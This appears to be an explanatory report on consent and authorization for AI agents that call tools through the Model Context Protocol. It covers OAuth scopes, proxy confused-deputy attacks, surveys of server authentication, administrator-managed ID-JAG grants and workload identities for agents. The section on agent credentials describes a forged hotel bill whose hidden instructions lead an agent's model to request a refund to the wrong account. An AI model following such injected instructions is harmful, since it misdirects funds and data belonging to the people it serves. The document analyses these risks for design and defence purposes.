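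The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists publishing all scopes as a common mistake and warns that users abandon consent dialogs that list too many. Broad scopes also weaken other parts of oversight. Revoking a broad token stops every workflow that relies on it, and a log entry with a catch-all scope doesn't show what the user wanted from each operation.

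The recommended alternative is to start with few permissions and request more when a task requires them. Suppose the assistant can read the employee's calendar and now needs to add the flight. The MCP server refuses the request and lists the missing scope, and the client sends her back to the authorization server. She can then make a more specific decision at a more useful time, but if she is away, the task has to wait.

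The July revision tells clients to combine the new scope with all those they previously requested. This keeps the new token from losing an earlier permission, so permissions accumulate. One passage in the specification refers to previously granted scopes, but the step-by-step instructions refer to previously requested ones. A client that follows the instructions literally might ask the employee again for something she has already declined.

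As in OAuth generally, her consent covers the connection and its scopes, not each action. The calendar's MCP server MUST limit how fast clients can call its tools, which is more than OAuth requires, but its operator chooses the limit. The operator can also change the set of tools after she connects. The server SHOULD notify subscribed clients of such changes, but no rule requires new consent if her existing scopes cover a new tool.

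### Optional use and local tools

These rules apply only if the developer chooses to use them. Authorization is OPTIONAL in MCP, and an implementation that supports it over the web SHOULD conform to the specification. The November 2025 text used the same words. A developer can therefore put an MCP server on the internet with no sign-in and still comply with the protocol.

When a tool runs on the user's own computer, the AI application starts the MCP server as a local program and exchanges messages with it through a channel called STDIO. Such servers SHOULD NOT use the OAuth procedure and should instead take credentials "from the environment", usually settings on that computer. If the employee's assistant reached her calendar this way, it might use a key that she or a colleague pasted into a configuration file months ago. No authorization server would show her the scopes or ask her to approve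 the connection.

This makes some sense, because a program on her computer may already have access to her files, and a sign-in page would not take that access away. The important decision is whether to run the program at all. Model Context Protocol guidance therefore requires a consent dialog for local servers that a user can install with one click. The application MUST show the full, exact command it will run, identify it as potentially dangerous, and get explicit approval. Model Context Protocol proposal 1024, which proposed this rule, cites the coding application Cursor as one that already had such a dialog.

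The rule should help developers, who can read a command and may notice that it uploads their private keys, but an office worker probably couldn't spot this. The dialog is also mandatory only for one-click installation, so a person who edits a configuration file by hand may never see it.

### A human who can refuse a tool call

Once the agent is connected, any further control over individual actions has to come mainly from the AI application. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop with the ability to deny" a tool call. But it also describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the language model can find and call them automatically. It adds that "the protocol itself does not mandate any specific user interaction model".

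The specification's overview uses stronger language. In the draft of the July revision, as it appeared on the official Model Context Protocol site in June 2026, the overview includes the sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". (A host is the AI application.) But the overview gives requirement words formal force "when, and only when, they appear in all capitals". The "must" here is in lower case, so the sentence is a principle rather than a formal requirement.

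A comparison with Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), the November overview, and with the official list of changes gives this picture:

| Provision | Wording in 2026 | Since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A human can refuse tool calls | SHOULD | No change listed |
| The application asks for confirmation of operations | SHOULD | No change listed |
| The user sees a tool's inputs before the call | SHOULD | No change listed |
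| The client logs tool use for audit | SHOULD | No change listed |
| The user consents before any tool runs | "must" | Same wording |
| The user consents before a server receives their data | "must" | Same wording |
| The user approves a server's request to use the application's language model | Absent from the overview | Previously "must" |

The last row concerns sampling, a feature the July revision deprecates. Sampling will keep working for at least twelve months, although the draft overview had already dropped the approval principle.

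The provisions also differ on how often an application should ask for the user's approval. The overview calls for consent before any tool runs, while one part of the tools page recommends confirmation for "operations" and another only for "sensitive operations". An application that asks before sending money but not before checking the weather would satisfy the last recommendation, but it would first have to work out which tools are sensitive. Clients MUST treat a server's descriptions of its tools' behavior as untrusted unless they trust the server, so they can't rely on an untrusted server to label its own dangerous tools.

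The overview states that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A tool call contains the tool's name, its arguments, and some technical information about the client. None of the required fields records whether a person approved the call. The calendar's MCP server can reject a token with too little scope, but it can't determine whether the assistant asked the employee. Someone would have to inspect the application to find out.

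MCP servers can now supply interactive screens, such as a seat map, for display inside the AI application. According to an official Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post, actions that start from such a screen go through the same audit and consent path as other tool calls. Their protection therefore also depends on how good the application's own prompts are.

The MCP specification says that applications SHOULD ask for approval before tool calls, so an application that never asks can still conform if its developer has a good enough reason. A requirement to ask before every call would be hard to follow, because an agent that works overnight has nobody to ask and few people would want to approve each weather lookup. Difficulty of enforcement doesn't explain the choice of SHOULD, since the specification uses MUST for the one-click installation dialog, which the protocol can't enforce either.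 The specification could have required approval only for certain actions, such as payments or deletions, or required every application to offer a setting that blocks unapproved calls.

### When a proxy reuses an earlier consent

MCP's most detailed consent requirements apply to proxies, which are MCP servers that connect many AI applications to someone else's service. If the calendar company has no MCP server, another company might run a proxy that calls the calendar for its users. The calendar's authorization server often identifies only the proxy as the client, whichever AI application made the request.

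Suppose the employee approves the proxy so that her assistant can use it. The calendar's authorization server stores a cookie in her browser to record her approval. Later, an attacker registers a different application with the proxy and gets her to click a link. The authorization server recognizes the proxy, finds the cookie, and skips the consent screen. Unless the proxy does its own check, it then gives the attacker's application access to her calendar under the approval she gave for her assistant.

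Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem. The proxy is the deputy because it uses authority the employee gave it on behalf of someone she never authorized. This can happen even when each part of the system works as designed. The calendar's authorization server correctly records that she approved the proxy, but it has no information about which application is using the proxy.

To prevent this, a proxy with a single fixed identifier MUST itself obtain her consent for each dynamically registered client before it forwards her to the calendar's authorization server. Under the more detailed Model Context Protocol guidance, it MUST also keep a record of which client identifiers each user has approved. Its consent page MUST name the application, list the calendar scopes it requests, and show where the tokens will go. If the proxy uses a cookie to store her answer, the cookie MUST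 refer to that specific client.

These rules are much firmer than those for an ordinary consent screen, probably because a known attack depends on skipping this screen. The first rule covers only clients that register dynamically, and the July revision is phasing out dynamic registration. An attacker could presumably publish a metadata document instead and carry out the same attack on a proxy that accepts any domain. A record of approved client identifiers would protect against both attacks.

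### How real MCP servers authenticate

Researchers have measured MCP authentication in several ways, with very different results. A widely repeated figure comes from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), published in October 2025 by the security company Astrix. Skverer collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model classify their README files, which give setup instructions. About 53% relied on static keys or access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Another 26.4% mentioned credentials that the model couldn't classify.

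Those numbers come from published code rather than running services, and the sample leaned toward popular projects. They mainly cover how an MCP server gains access to the service behind it, such as GitHub or a database, not how an AI application gains access to the MCP server. Many MCP servers run locally, and for those the specification calls for taking credentials from the environment. Skverer found that 79% of API keys came from environment variables. That may be poor security, but it doesn't show that developers ignored MCP's authorization rules. Astrix also sells products for managing credentials and released a free one with the study.

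Zhou and colleagues examined live servers instead. In a study from May 2026, they used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 candidates, then sent each an MCP greeting. They confirmed 7,973 remote servers. When they checked 100 of these by hand, only one turned out to be something else. The authors of *Exposed by Design* took a smaller sample of internet-facing servers that August:

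| Study | Sample | No authentication | Static token or key | OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer, October 2025 | 5,205 code repositories | Not measured | 53% | 8.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 live remote servers | 40.55% | 29.00% | 30.45% |

In *Exposed by Design* (2026), 380 of 414 audited servers, or 91.8%, had no OAuth. Most had no authentication or a fixed token, and some of those tokens were empty or easy to guess. Different sampling may explain the large gap between the 91.8% and the 30% that Zhou and colleagues found, since servers that require a sign-in are harder to audit from outside. The larger sample seems the better guide to remote servers in general. The GitHub figures can't be used as an earlier point on the same trend.

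By Zhou and colleagues' figures, about 70% of the remote servers don't use the OAuth procedure that would bring the employee to a consent screen. A static key can keep strangers out, but it gives her no standard way to sign in, see the scopes, and approve them. Many of the open servers probably matter little, since most of those Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations, although one exposed more than 5,000 records from a company's customer database. *Exposed by Design* also found 687 tools that required no credential and were advertised as running operating system commands.

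Scans like these count servers rather than users, so they can't show whether a few large companies' servers handle most of the traffic. They also miss servers inside private networks. Deployed servers may be well behind the current specification. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 reachable services on 28 April 2026, and 89.4% used the March 2025 version of the protocol. The scan itself may have inflated that share, because an MCP server of that generation normally agrees to whatever supported version the client proposes.

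Using OAuth doesn't guarantee a secure connection either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one security flaw in every one, 325 in total. Their tests required servers that allowed dynamic registration, and they had to leave out 316 servers behind strict company access controls, so the results describe the more open part of the ecosystem. Of the 119 MCP servers, 81 connected onward to another service, the arrangement in which confused deputy problems arise. Zhou and colleagues also excluded seven servers that responded to an authorization request immediately, without any user interaction.

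## Approval by an administrator instead of the user

Under the ordinary rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the employee approves each tool her assistant connects to. Her employer can remove the need for those approvals with Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional MCP extension that lets an administrator approve a tool once for the whole staff. MCP's maintainers declared the extension stable on 18 June 2026. In their announcement, they call repeated consent prompts one of the biggest problems companies have in managing MCP connections.

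The extension relies on a signed statement called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. (A JWT is a common format for signed tokens.) Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) define it in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, an IETF working group draft that was still unfinished when the stable extension came out. They call the general pattern Cross-App Access. When one application requests an employee's data from another, the identity provider that signs her in to both applications decides whether to allow the request. This is a stricter version of identity chaining, and it uses token exchange.

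### From sign-in to access token

An administrator has to prepare the connection. The employer sets up trust between its identity provider and both the assistant and the calendar service, and permits the assistant to act for users at that service with certain scopes. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* and the IETF draft then describe these steps:

1. The employee signs in to the assistant through her employer's identity provider. The assistant receives an ID token, which is a signed statement of who she is, and perhaps a refresh token.
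2. The assistant sends the ID token back to the identity provider and asks for an ID-JAG. It has to name the calendar's authorization server, and it can list the scopes it wants.
3. The identity provider applies the administrator's policy, which can depend on the employee's groups, her role, and conditions such as how she signed in. It can refuse the request, grant fewer scopes, or require a stronger sign-in.
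4. If the policy allows the connection, the identity provider returns an ID-JAG. In the draft's sample response it lasts 300 seconds.
5. The assistant presents the ID-JAG to the calendar's authorization server. That server MUST check that the ID-JAG is meant for it and that the assistant is the client named inside. It then applies its own policy and issues an access token, which lasts 86,400 seconds, or one day, in the sample.
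6. The assistant calls the calendar's MCP server with the access token.

For the work trip, the ID-JAG might contain the following, leaving out the signature:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.employer.example",
  "sub": "employee@employer.example",
  "aud": "https://login.calendar.example",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "resource": "https://mcp.calendar.example",
  "scope": "calendar.read calendar.write",
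  "jti": "7c1e52d9",
  "iat": 1796470200,
  "exp": 1796470500
}
```

The calendar's server SHOULD NOT issue its own refresh token. When the access token expires, the assistant normally gets a new ID-JAG, which it can do while the employee is away if it has a refresh token from the identity provider. The identity provider can apply the policy again each time it issues an ID-JAG. With an ordinary refresh token from the calendar company, the assistant could renew its access without involving the employer's systems, so the employer could not reapply the policy.

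The ID-JAG identifies the employee and the application, but not necessarily the agent, because the `act` claim is optional. Parecki and colleagues leave future extensions to define how an identity provider should check and record an actor. They also warn that the client's identity is no substitute for the actor's.

### What the employee sees and can refuse

The employee's part usually ends when she signs in. Parecki and colleagues write that the calendar's authorization server doesn't need to get consent from the resource owner "again", which suggests that she gave it earlier. But in their example with an AI agent, the user has only signed in to the agent, which asks the identity provider for her basic profile and email address. By signing in, she agrees, at most, to let the agent know who she is. The agent later requests read and write access to an outside tool in a message she never sees.

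The remaining consent comes from the employer's administrator, who decides which applications may reach which services, and from the service, which decides whether to accept that decision. Atlassian, which supports the extension in its own MCP server, says an employer's approval only allows a request to be considered. Atlassian still decides whether the user is valid and whether to narrow the scopes. The employer and the service both apply rules they set beforehand, without asking the employee.

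The user opens the assistant for the first time and finds her tools already connected. Atlassian's engineers write that when this succeeds, "users barely notice it". The first use of a tool can also happen without a prompt. According to WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA and your MCP server needs a new grant* (2026), Anthropic's Claude normally shows a "Connect" card when an MCP server refuses a call because it has no token. If the employer has configured the extension, Claude instead gets a token in the background and retries the call. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, points out that consent pages also let people choose an account or workspace. Without that page, the service has to work out the account or workspace from the ID-JAG.

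The employee can still stop using the assistant or avoid requests that involve her calendar, although she may not be able to predict which tools it will choose. If the application asks her before making a tool call, as MCP recommends, she can also refuse it. But she can turn off the calendar and keep the expense system connected only if the application offers that option, because none of the six steps provides it.

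The draft's rules for requesting, issuing and redeeming an ID-JAG do not require anyone to notify the user about the connection. Model Context Protocol guidance instructs application developers not to send the user to the service's authorization page, and doesn't tell them to show anything in its place. OAuth 2.1's recommendations for consent prompts apply only when there is a prompt. An application can do more than the specifications require. For example, Atlassian notes that its connector is visible to users in Claude, though a list of connected services may not show what the assistant can do with each one.

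Some employees should still get a consent screen, because Parecki and colleagues recommend ID-JAGs only for confidential clients. These are applications that can keep a credential secret, such as those running on a company's servers. Applications that can't, including many desktop programs, SHOULD use the ordinary flow, where the user can consent, so whether an employee gets to decide may depend on where the assistant's code runs.

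### Twelve decisions instead of 6,000

AI Beat (2026) gives the example of a 500-person engineering department that connects twelve tools. If every employee approves every tool, the department goes through 500 × 12 = 6,000 consent screens. With the extension, an administrator makes twelve decisions. The difference continues after the initial setup:

| Event | Screens if employees approve | Decisions if an administrator approves |
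|---|---|---|
| Initial setup | 6,000 | 12 |
| One new employee | 12 | 0, if existing groups cover the role |
| One new tool | 500 | 1 |
| Separate rules for eight teams | 6,000 | Up to 96 |

An administrator could also make much better decisions with the same amount of staff time. If each employee spent one minute on each consent screen, the department would use 100 hours. In about that time, an administrator could spend a full working day examining each of the twelve tools, and could read the vendor's security documents or test the tool. An employee at a consent screen is unlikely to do either.

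Tabata and Obuchi (2026), who support the extension, repeat South's worry about reflexive approval in *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak*, again without measurements. Each employee sees only twelve of the 6,000 screens, so the total makes the burden on each person look larger than it is. Someone could read twelve with reasonable care, although requests for additional scopes would add to the number.

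A stronger argument for administrator approval is that it can replace the workarounds companies use when individual approval is too much trouble. The Model Context Protocol announcement warns of "brittle workarounds", and the database company Supabase provides an example. Its security chief, Bil Harmer, says in Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* that people could previously use Supabase through Claude only if they owned the organization's account or their company handed out personal access tokens. A short-lived token issued under a written policy is clearly better for oversight than a key that a colleague passes around, even if the employee never sees a consent screen.

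Central approval also gives the security team a list of which applications can reach which services. If employees connect tools themselves, the employer may not know that a connection exists. An employee might also link a personal account to a work tool by mistake. Anthropic lets administrators prevent this by requiring a connector to go through the identity provider. This requirement is a separate setting, so an employer that leaves it off may still have connections that its identity provider has no record of.

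When someone leaves, the administrator can end their access at the identity provider instead of at each of twelve services, though access tokens already issued may keep working until they expire.

According to Anthropic, an administrator already had to enable each connector in Claude before employees could authorize it, which the comparison between 6,000 and 12 leaves out. The old arrangement therefore involved twelve administrator decisions followed by 6,000 employee decisions, and the extension removes the employee decisions. An employee who knows that her calendar contains a confidential client's name used to be able to refuse access after the administrator had enabled the connector.

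### What one approval covers

A scope such as `calendar.write` grants the same access whether an employee or an administrator approves it, but an employee who connects the tool herself knows what she is working on at the time. An administrator approves the connection before most of the tasks exist, for people whose work may have little in common, and a mistake in the policy affects all of them at once.

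Supporters can reply that administrators don't have to give everyone the same access. The identity provider can limit the expense tool to people who file expenses, give most staff read-only access to the calendar, and change an employee's permissions when she moves to another team. This answers much of the objection about covering too many people. Administrators have to make more decisions, up to 96 for eight teams and twelve tools, but that is still manageable.

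Groups and roles are less useful for distinguishing between tasks. A rule that lets the sales team write to calendars covers both a meeting the employee requested and one the agent created because it misunderstood a request. ID-JAGs can carry `authorization_details`, an optional field that describes permissions more precisely than scopes do. In the sample, it limits an application to reading messages in a chat service. An employer could use this field to exclude deletions if the identity provider and the service both support a vocabulary that can express that limit. The administrator would still be setting a limit in advance rather than approving a particular deletion.

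Customers seem to want finer control too. Anthropic quotes Andrew Meinert, a director of system operations and AI, in support of the extension. He says it works especially well alongside selective control of individual tools. For example, a calendar's MCP server might offer both "list appointments" and "delete event", and an administrator might want to allow only the first.

The identity provider can also require the employee to sign in again before it issues an ID-JAG. In the draft's example, her last sign-in must be no more than five seconds old. This is a useful moment for oversight, but the draft uses it only to confirm her identity, and she may not learn which service the agent wants to reach.

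An employer has a good claim to decide about its own calendar accounts and its own money, but that claim doesn't cover every use in the draft. Parecki and colleagues also describe a business that signs its customers in to an application and then obtains tokens for outside services, such as analytics or fraud detection, without showing each customer a separate prompt. The business is then approving access on behalf of people who don't work for it. In another example, an email program accesses someone's calendar at a different company with no user interaction. Model Context Protocol documentation calls approval by the individual "ideal" for consumer applications because it gives people control over what can access their data. The underlying IETF draft doesn't make this distinction between employees and consumers.

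### Dependence on the identity provider

If the identity provider stops working, the assistant can't get new ID-JAGs, but it can keep using its existing access tokens until they expire. Short token lifetimes help an employer remove a former employee's access, but would also make the assistant lose access sooner during an outage. A mistaken policy change could disconnect every employee from a tool, or connect them all to one they shouldn't be able to use.

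An attacker who controlled the identity provider could obtain ID-JAGs in any employee's name. Single sign-on already creates most of this risk, since the same attacker could sign in as the employee at every service that trusts the provider. The extension adds a route that software can use at scale without opening a browser. Theft from the assistant is a more distinctive risk. An attacker who stole both the assistant's credentials and the refresh token it holds for an employee could try to get tokens for all twelve services, whereas a refresh token from the calendar company would have given access only to the calendar.

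Several checks limit the damage. A thief with only the ID-JAG can't redeem it without the assistant's own credentials. An ID-JAG for the calendar doesn't work at the expense system, and each service should accept statements about a customer's users only from that customer's identity provider. Tabata and Obuchi emphasize that both the identity provider and the service can apply policy. A careful calendar company could refuse to give any agent permission to delete events, even if a customer's administrator had approved it. The service's policy protects the employee only if it is stricter than the employer's, and a service that simply accepts the employer's decisions still conforms.

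The identity provider's records also cover less than the MCP announcement's phrase "one auditable trail" might suggest. The provider can log that it issued an ID-JAG for the calendar, but the assistant then calls the MCP server directly. Only the assistant and the calendar service can record those calls, and a day's worth of them could follow a single entry at the identity provider.

The administrator's control is also limited to services that already trust the employer's identity provider. That trust is plausible for a calendar or expense system that the employer pays for, but less likely for a hotel chain that the travel company's agent finds during a booking. WorkOS adds that the extension does nothing for an MCP server with no authentication, because that server doesn't require a token. Such servers are common, and an employer that wants to keep its agents away from them needs a control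 in the AI application or on the network.

### Products and interoperability tests

The extension works only if the identity provider, the AI application and the service all support it. Anthropic released its version for Claude as a beta in June 2026 and made it generally available on 24 August. WorkOS reported this support two days later, and Tabata and Obuchi described the work on Keycloak in September:

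| Part | Available | Preview or experimental |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Okta | Keycloak |
| AI application | Claude | Visual Studio Code |
| Service | Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Datadog, Figma, Granola, Linear, Notion, Slack, Supabase | Exa, Miro and Zoom announced |

"Available" here means that Claude customers could connect to the service. Atlassian described its own support as a private beta. Archestra also uses the extension in its MCP client. Keycloak advises against using its version in production, so in late summer, employers that wanted the extension in Claude had to use Okta. According to WorkOS's summary of the Visual Studio Code release notes, Microsoft describes ID-JAG as an emerging standard without wide adoption, but companies are using it. Ramp, a financial software company, reported that it had provisioned connectors for 2,000 employees through Okta.

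There is no independent evidence yet that different vendors' products work together. The OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit Dec 2026 MCP Security Interoperability Event* sets out tests in which an AI application, an identity provider and an authorization server from different participants try to complete the exchange. Participants had until 16 October to show one successful test, and the organizers plan to present the results at a conference in Las Vegas on 7–9 December 2026.

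The test for Enterprise-Managed Authorization is easy to pass. A product passes if a partner confirms that it handled a valid ID-JAG, which involves checking the issuer, the audience, the token type, the signature and the client's identifier. Support for scopes is a separate, optional row. The tests don't cover whether an identity provider refuses an employee whom the policy excludes, or whether an employee's access ends after an administrator removes it.

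## Agents with an identity and access of their own

With an ID-JAG, an agent gets its access through an employee who has signed in, but some agents have no such employee. For example, the finance department might set up a travel desk agent that runs every night, compares hotel bills with the expense system, and files corrections. Nobody is signed in while it works, and the bills concern hundreds of people, so the agent needs its own identity, and somebody has to decide in advance what it may do.

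Companies already run many programs like this, such as nightly backups. Engineers call a running piece of software a workload and have standards for identifying one. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) argues that an AI agent is also a workload, and that these standards, combined with OAuth, meet its core needs.

### The agent as a workload

Kasselman and colleagues describe an agent as a loop of calls to a language model and to tools, which continues until the model or the agent's own code ends it. No user has to be involved at the start or the finish, because a scheduled job can start the loop and the agent doesn't have to report to anyone when it ends.

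On this view, the agent is an ordinary program that calls the language model as a service, so workload standards fit it fairly well. But the finance department could switch the travel desk agent to a different model, and perhaps change how it behaves, without having to give it a new identity.

Kasselman and colleagues call their model the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). It has eight components, which one product or several could provide:

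| Component | Purpose | Main rule in the July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Names the agent | Exactly one per agent (MUST) |
| Credentials | Prove that the agent holds the identifier | An expiry time (MUST) and a short life (SHOULD) |
| Provisioning | Issues and renews credentials | No particular check on the agent required |
| Authentication | Proves the agent's identity to a tool or service | A choice of methods |
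| Authorization | Determines what the agent may access | OAuth recommended |
| Monitoring | Records and responds to what happens | Audit logs (MUST) |
| Policy | Sets the rules for the other components | Out of scope |
| Compliance | Compares the agent's behavior with the policy | Criteria out of scope |

The policy component covers the rules for what the travel desk agent may do with people's expenses. Kasselman and colleagues leave these rules to each organization because risks and regulations differ.

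The authors work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. They propose no new protocol. One of them, Lombardo, recalls in *Assembly Required* that several standards groups were each looking at agents from their own perspective. The authors brought the draft to the IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE). *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), by two Huawei employees, had already suggested using the group's standards to give agents independent identities.

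At a June meeting recorded in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Yaron Sheffer supported the AIMS work but said the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards" and wanted to know how its WIMSE and OAuth parts fit together. The authors asked the working group to adopt the draft in July, and it has since done so. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, links to the draft under its new name, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The group now controls the text and may change the rules in the table.

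### Identifiers, keys and checks

A WIMSE identifier is a web-style address that names one workload within a trust domain, which is a set of systems that rely on the same issuer. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, defines one widely used kind. The travel desk agent's SPIFFE identifier might be `spiffe://employer.example/finance/travel-desk`, where `employer.example` is the trust domain.

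Anyone can copy an identifier, so the agent also needs a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. It gets and uses one as follows:

1. The employer's platform starts the agent, and a provisioning service collects information about the program and the machine it runs on.
2. If the information satisfies the operator's rules, the service issues a credential, which is a signed statement linking the identifier to a public key. The agent holds the matching private key.
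3. The agent presents the credential to another system and signs its request with the private key.
4. The other system checks the credential and the signature, then decides whether to allow the request.
5. Before the credential expires, the agent gets a new one, and the provisioning service can repeat its checks.

Kasselman and colleagues write that provisioning must run autonomously, so no person approves each credential. The decision in step 4 is separate. The IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026) defines the credential but does not cover policy or message authorization.

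This improves on the keys that many agents use now. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho (2026), in *Workload Identity Practices*, describe an industry shift from secrets that programs must manage to credentials from the platform they run on. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" because the keys last a long time, are hard to replace, and don't identify who is using them. A thief who copies a key-bound credential can't use it without the private key, but AIMS also accepts SPIFFE's bearer format, which lacks this protection.

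The checks in step 1 can use evidence from the hardware, a comparison of the software with its published version, or just the operator's word. AIMS doesn't require any particular check. Even a thorough one would only establish that the employer's genuine agent is running on an approved machine. If the agent's model read a forged hotel bill with hidden instructions, the agent would still pass, because the instructions don't change the program or the machine.

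Kasselman and colleagues say the language model MUST NOT have access to the agent's credentials, so that hidden instructions can't trick it into revealing them. In practice, the model outputs the name of a tool and the details of the call, and the surrounding program adds the credential afterwards. This protects the credential from theft but not from misuse. If the forged bill leads the model to request a refund to the wrong account, the program will still attach a valid credential.

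The rule also depends on how the operator builds the agent. A model that can run commands on the agent's machine might find the credential in a file there. The expense system couldn't tell from a valid credential whether the model had seen it.

### What an agent identifier refers to

AIMS gives each agent exactly one identifier, but its definition of an agent doesn't settle what counts as one. An operator could issue identifiers at several levels:

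| Identifier for | Travel desk example | What a service could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | The employer | Block all of the employer's agents |
| The software | Every copy of the travel desk agent | Set one rule for all copies |
| A running copy | The copy on one server | Block a hijacked copy and let others continue |
| A session | Last night's check of the bills | Limit access to that session |
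| A subagent | A helper that the agent started to read the bills | Give the helper less access |

The OAuth and WIMSE working groups discussed this problem in a joint session at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the groups examined the assumptions behind OAuth's client identifiers. Flanagan adds that people have not always distinguished software from a particular instance of it. This mattered less when the client was a single printing website.

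One client identifier may now represent a platform that runs many agents at once. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes adding an identifier for each running agent, along with information about its platform, model and runtime environment. Without such an identifier, the expense system might have to block every agent on a platform to stop one.

The proposals put the agent's identifier in different token claims. Kasselman and colleagues put it in `client_id`. McGuinness uses `client_id` for the platform and puts the agent in `act` when it works for a user, or in `sub` when it works for itself. A service that looked only at `client_id` could therefore mistake a platform for a single agent.

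According to the minutes of an IETF meeting in July 2026, Karthik Rampalli told the WIMSE group that subagents often use the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request appears to come from the parent. One participant asked how this could happen if the credential is bound to a key. Presumably it can when the parent and its subagents run inside the same program and share the key. In that case, the expense system couldn't give the bill-reading helper less access than its parent, and the expense system's log wouldn't show which of them made a change.

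One participant at the July meeting opposed adopting the AIMS draft at that stage because it "conflates" definitions. Another didn't believe that all agents are workloads, and asked whether a program with only a client identifier and a secret would qualify. An assistant on an employee's laptop might be a hard case because there may be no platform to issue its credentials.

More precise identifiers also reduce privacy. Flanagan worries that services could use them to link a person's activities across different parts of life. If the employee's personal assistant shows the same identifier to a hotel, a clinic and a recruiter, those services could connect her dealings with them without knowing her name. Kasselman and colleagues tell implementers to limit the personal information in tokens, but they also want the agent's identifier to stay stable so that permissions and audit records can rely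 on it. A new identifier for each session would protect the employee's privacy better, but it would make it harder for a service to recognize an agent that misbehaved the day before.

### From an instruction to a list of permissions

Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's task its mission and note that people usually express it in ordinary language. The finance department might write, "Check last night's hotel bills and fix any errors." Before the agent can request access, something has to turn that sentence into permissions, such as reading the bills and changing entries in the expense system. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen in a planning step, but treat the process as out of scope.

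Kasselman and colleagues recommend that agents request the minimum access needed for the task, but they don't specify who does the planning. If the agent's own language model does it, the model chooses the permissions that are supposed to limit it, and the minimum depends on how it interprets the instruction. "Fix any errors" could mean adding a note, changing an amount, or reclaiming money from an employee, and each needs different access.

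An OAuth authorization server normally receives the requested scopes without the instruction that led to them. It can check whether the travel desk agent may change expense entries, but not whether the finance department wanted it to. The omission makes sense in a document about combining existing standards, because the OAuth and workload standards it relies on don't cover translating instructions into scopes either. But a misread instruction would pass every later check as a valid request.

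### Access with no delegating user

When an agent acts on its own behalf, Kasselman and colleagues recommend OAuth's client credentials grant. The agent proves its identity to the authorization server, specifies the access it is requesting, and receives an access token, with no browser, consent screen or user involved.

This grant was already part of Hardt's 2012 framework. A client can use it to reach its own data, or someone else's data if the authorization server has agreed beforehand. The framework does not cover how to reach that agreement. AIMS mainly changes how the agent proves its identity, replacing a stored secret with a workload credential. For the travel desk agent, the human decision would come when an administrator registers it with the expense system and sets its permissions.

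Registration works for one agent but becomes a burden when employees create many. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes platforms where people create a separate agent for each chat channel, code repository or automated process. The person who creates an agent usually can't issue credentials for the services it needs. Companies therefore tend to share one credential among all their agents, so the services can't tell the agents apart.

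Carleton, who works at Anthropic, proposed a solution in August 2026. By the version of 2 November, the draft had four more authors: Nick Steele of OpenAI, Aaron Parecki of Okta, Arndt Schwenkschuster of Defakto Security, and Brian Campbell of Ping Identity. The service trusts a platform once and then accepts agents from it that it has never seen. In the August version, this works as follows:

1. An administrator tells the expense system's authorization server to trust the agent platform's issuer for this employer. The administrator also sets which agent properties give which permissions. For example, agents in the `finance-ops` group may correct expenses.
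2. Someone in finance creates the travel desk agent on the platform. Creating it MUST NOT require any earlier contact with the administrator or the expense system.
3. When the agent needs access, the platform signs a statement, called a grant, that identifies the agent and lists its properties.
4. The agent presents the grant to the authorization server, which checks the signature against the platform's published keys. If the issuer is on its list, the server MUST accept the agent's identifier even if it is new.
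5. The server issues a short-lived access token, and its policy and the expense system's determine what the agent may do. It MUST NOT issue a refresh token, so the agent has to present a valid grant whenever it needs another access token.

The contents of the grant might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://employer.agents.platform.example",
  "sub": "wimse://employer.agents.platform.example/agent/4b81c0de",
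  "aud": ["https://login.expenses.example",
          "https://login.expenses.example/token"],
  "iat": 1796470200,
  "exp": 1796470500,
  "jti": "e20f6a71",
  "name": "Travel Desk Agent",
  "groups": ["finance-ops"]
}
```

The platform MUST use a separate issuer for each customer, which helps prevent another company's agent from passing as the employer's. Carleton makes the agent the subject of the grant and deliberately leaves the meaning of `client_id` open. This is a third arrangement, different from those of AIMS and McGuinness.

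The grant in this example lasts five minutes, as in Carleton's sample. In the simplest setup, the authorization server doesn't authenticate the client that presents the grant, so anyone who steals it could use it until it expires. Carleton listed binding the grant to a key as unfinished work.

The proposal is at an early stage. Campbell and the other authors call the November version "exploratory" and write that it doesn't describe a shipped or committed design or represent their employers' plans. They haven't decided whether the mechanism needs its own document. In August, most sections were placeholders, including the security analysis and most of the rules for agent properties. The broader practice of letting services trust a platform's credentials is already in use, and the June minutes link to documentation for it from OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake.

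### Where a human still decides

The administrator approves a category of agents before most of them exist. When an employee later creates the travel desk agent, the platform identifies which category it belongs to. Neither the administrator nor anyone else responsible for the expense system has to approve that particular agent.

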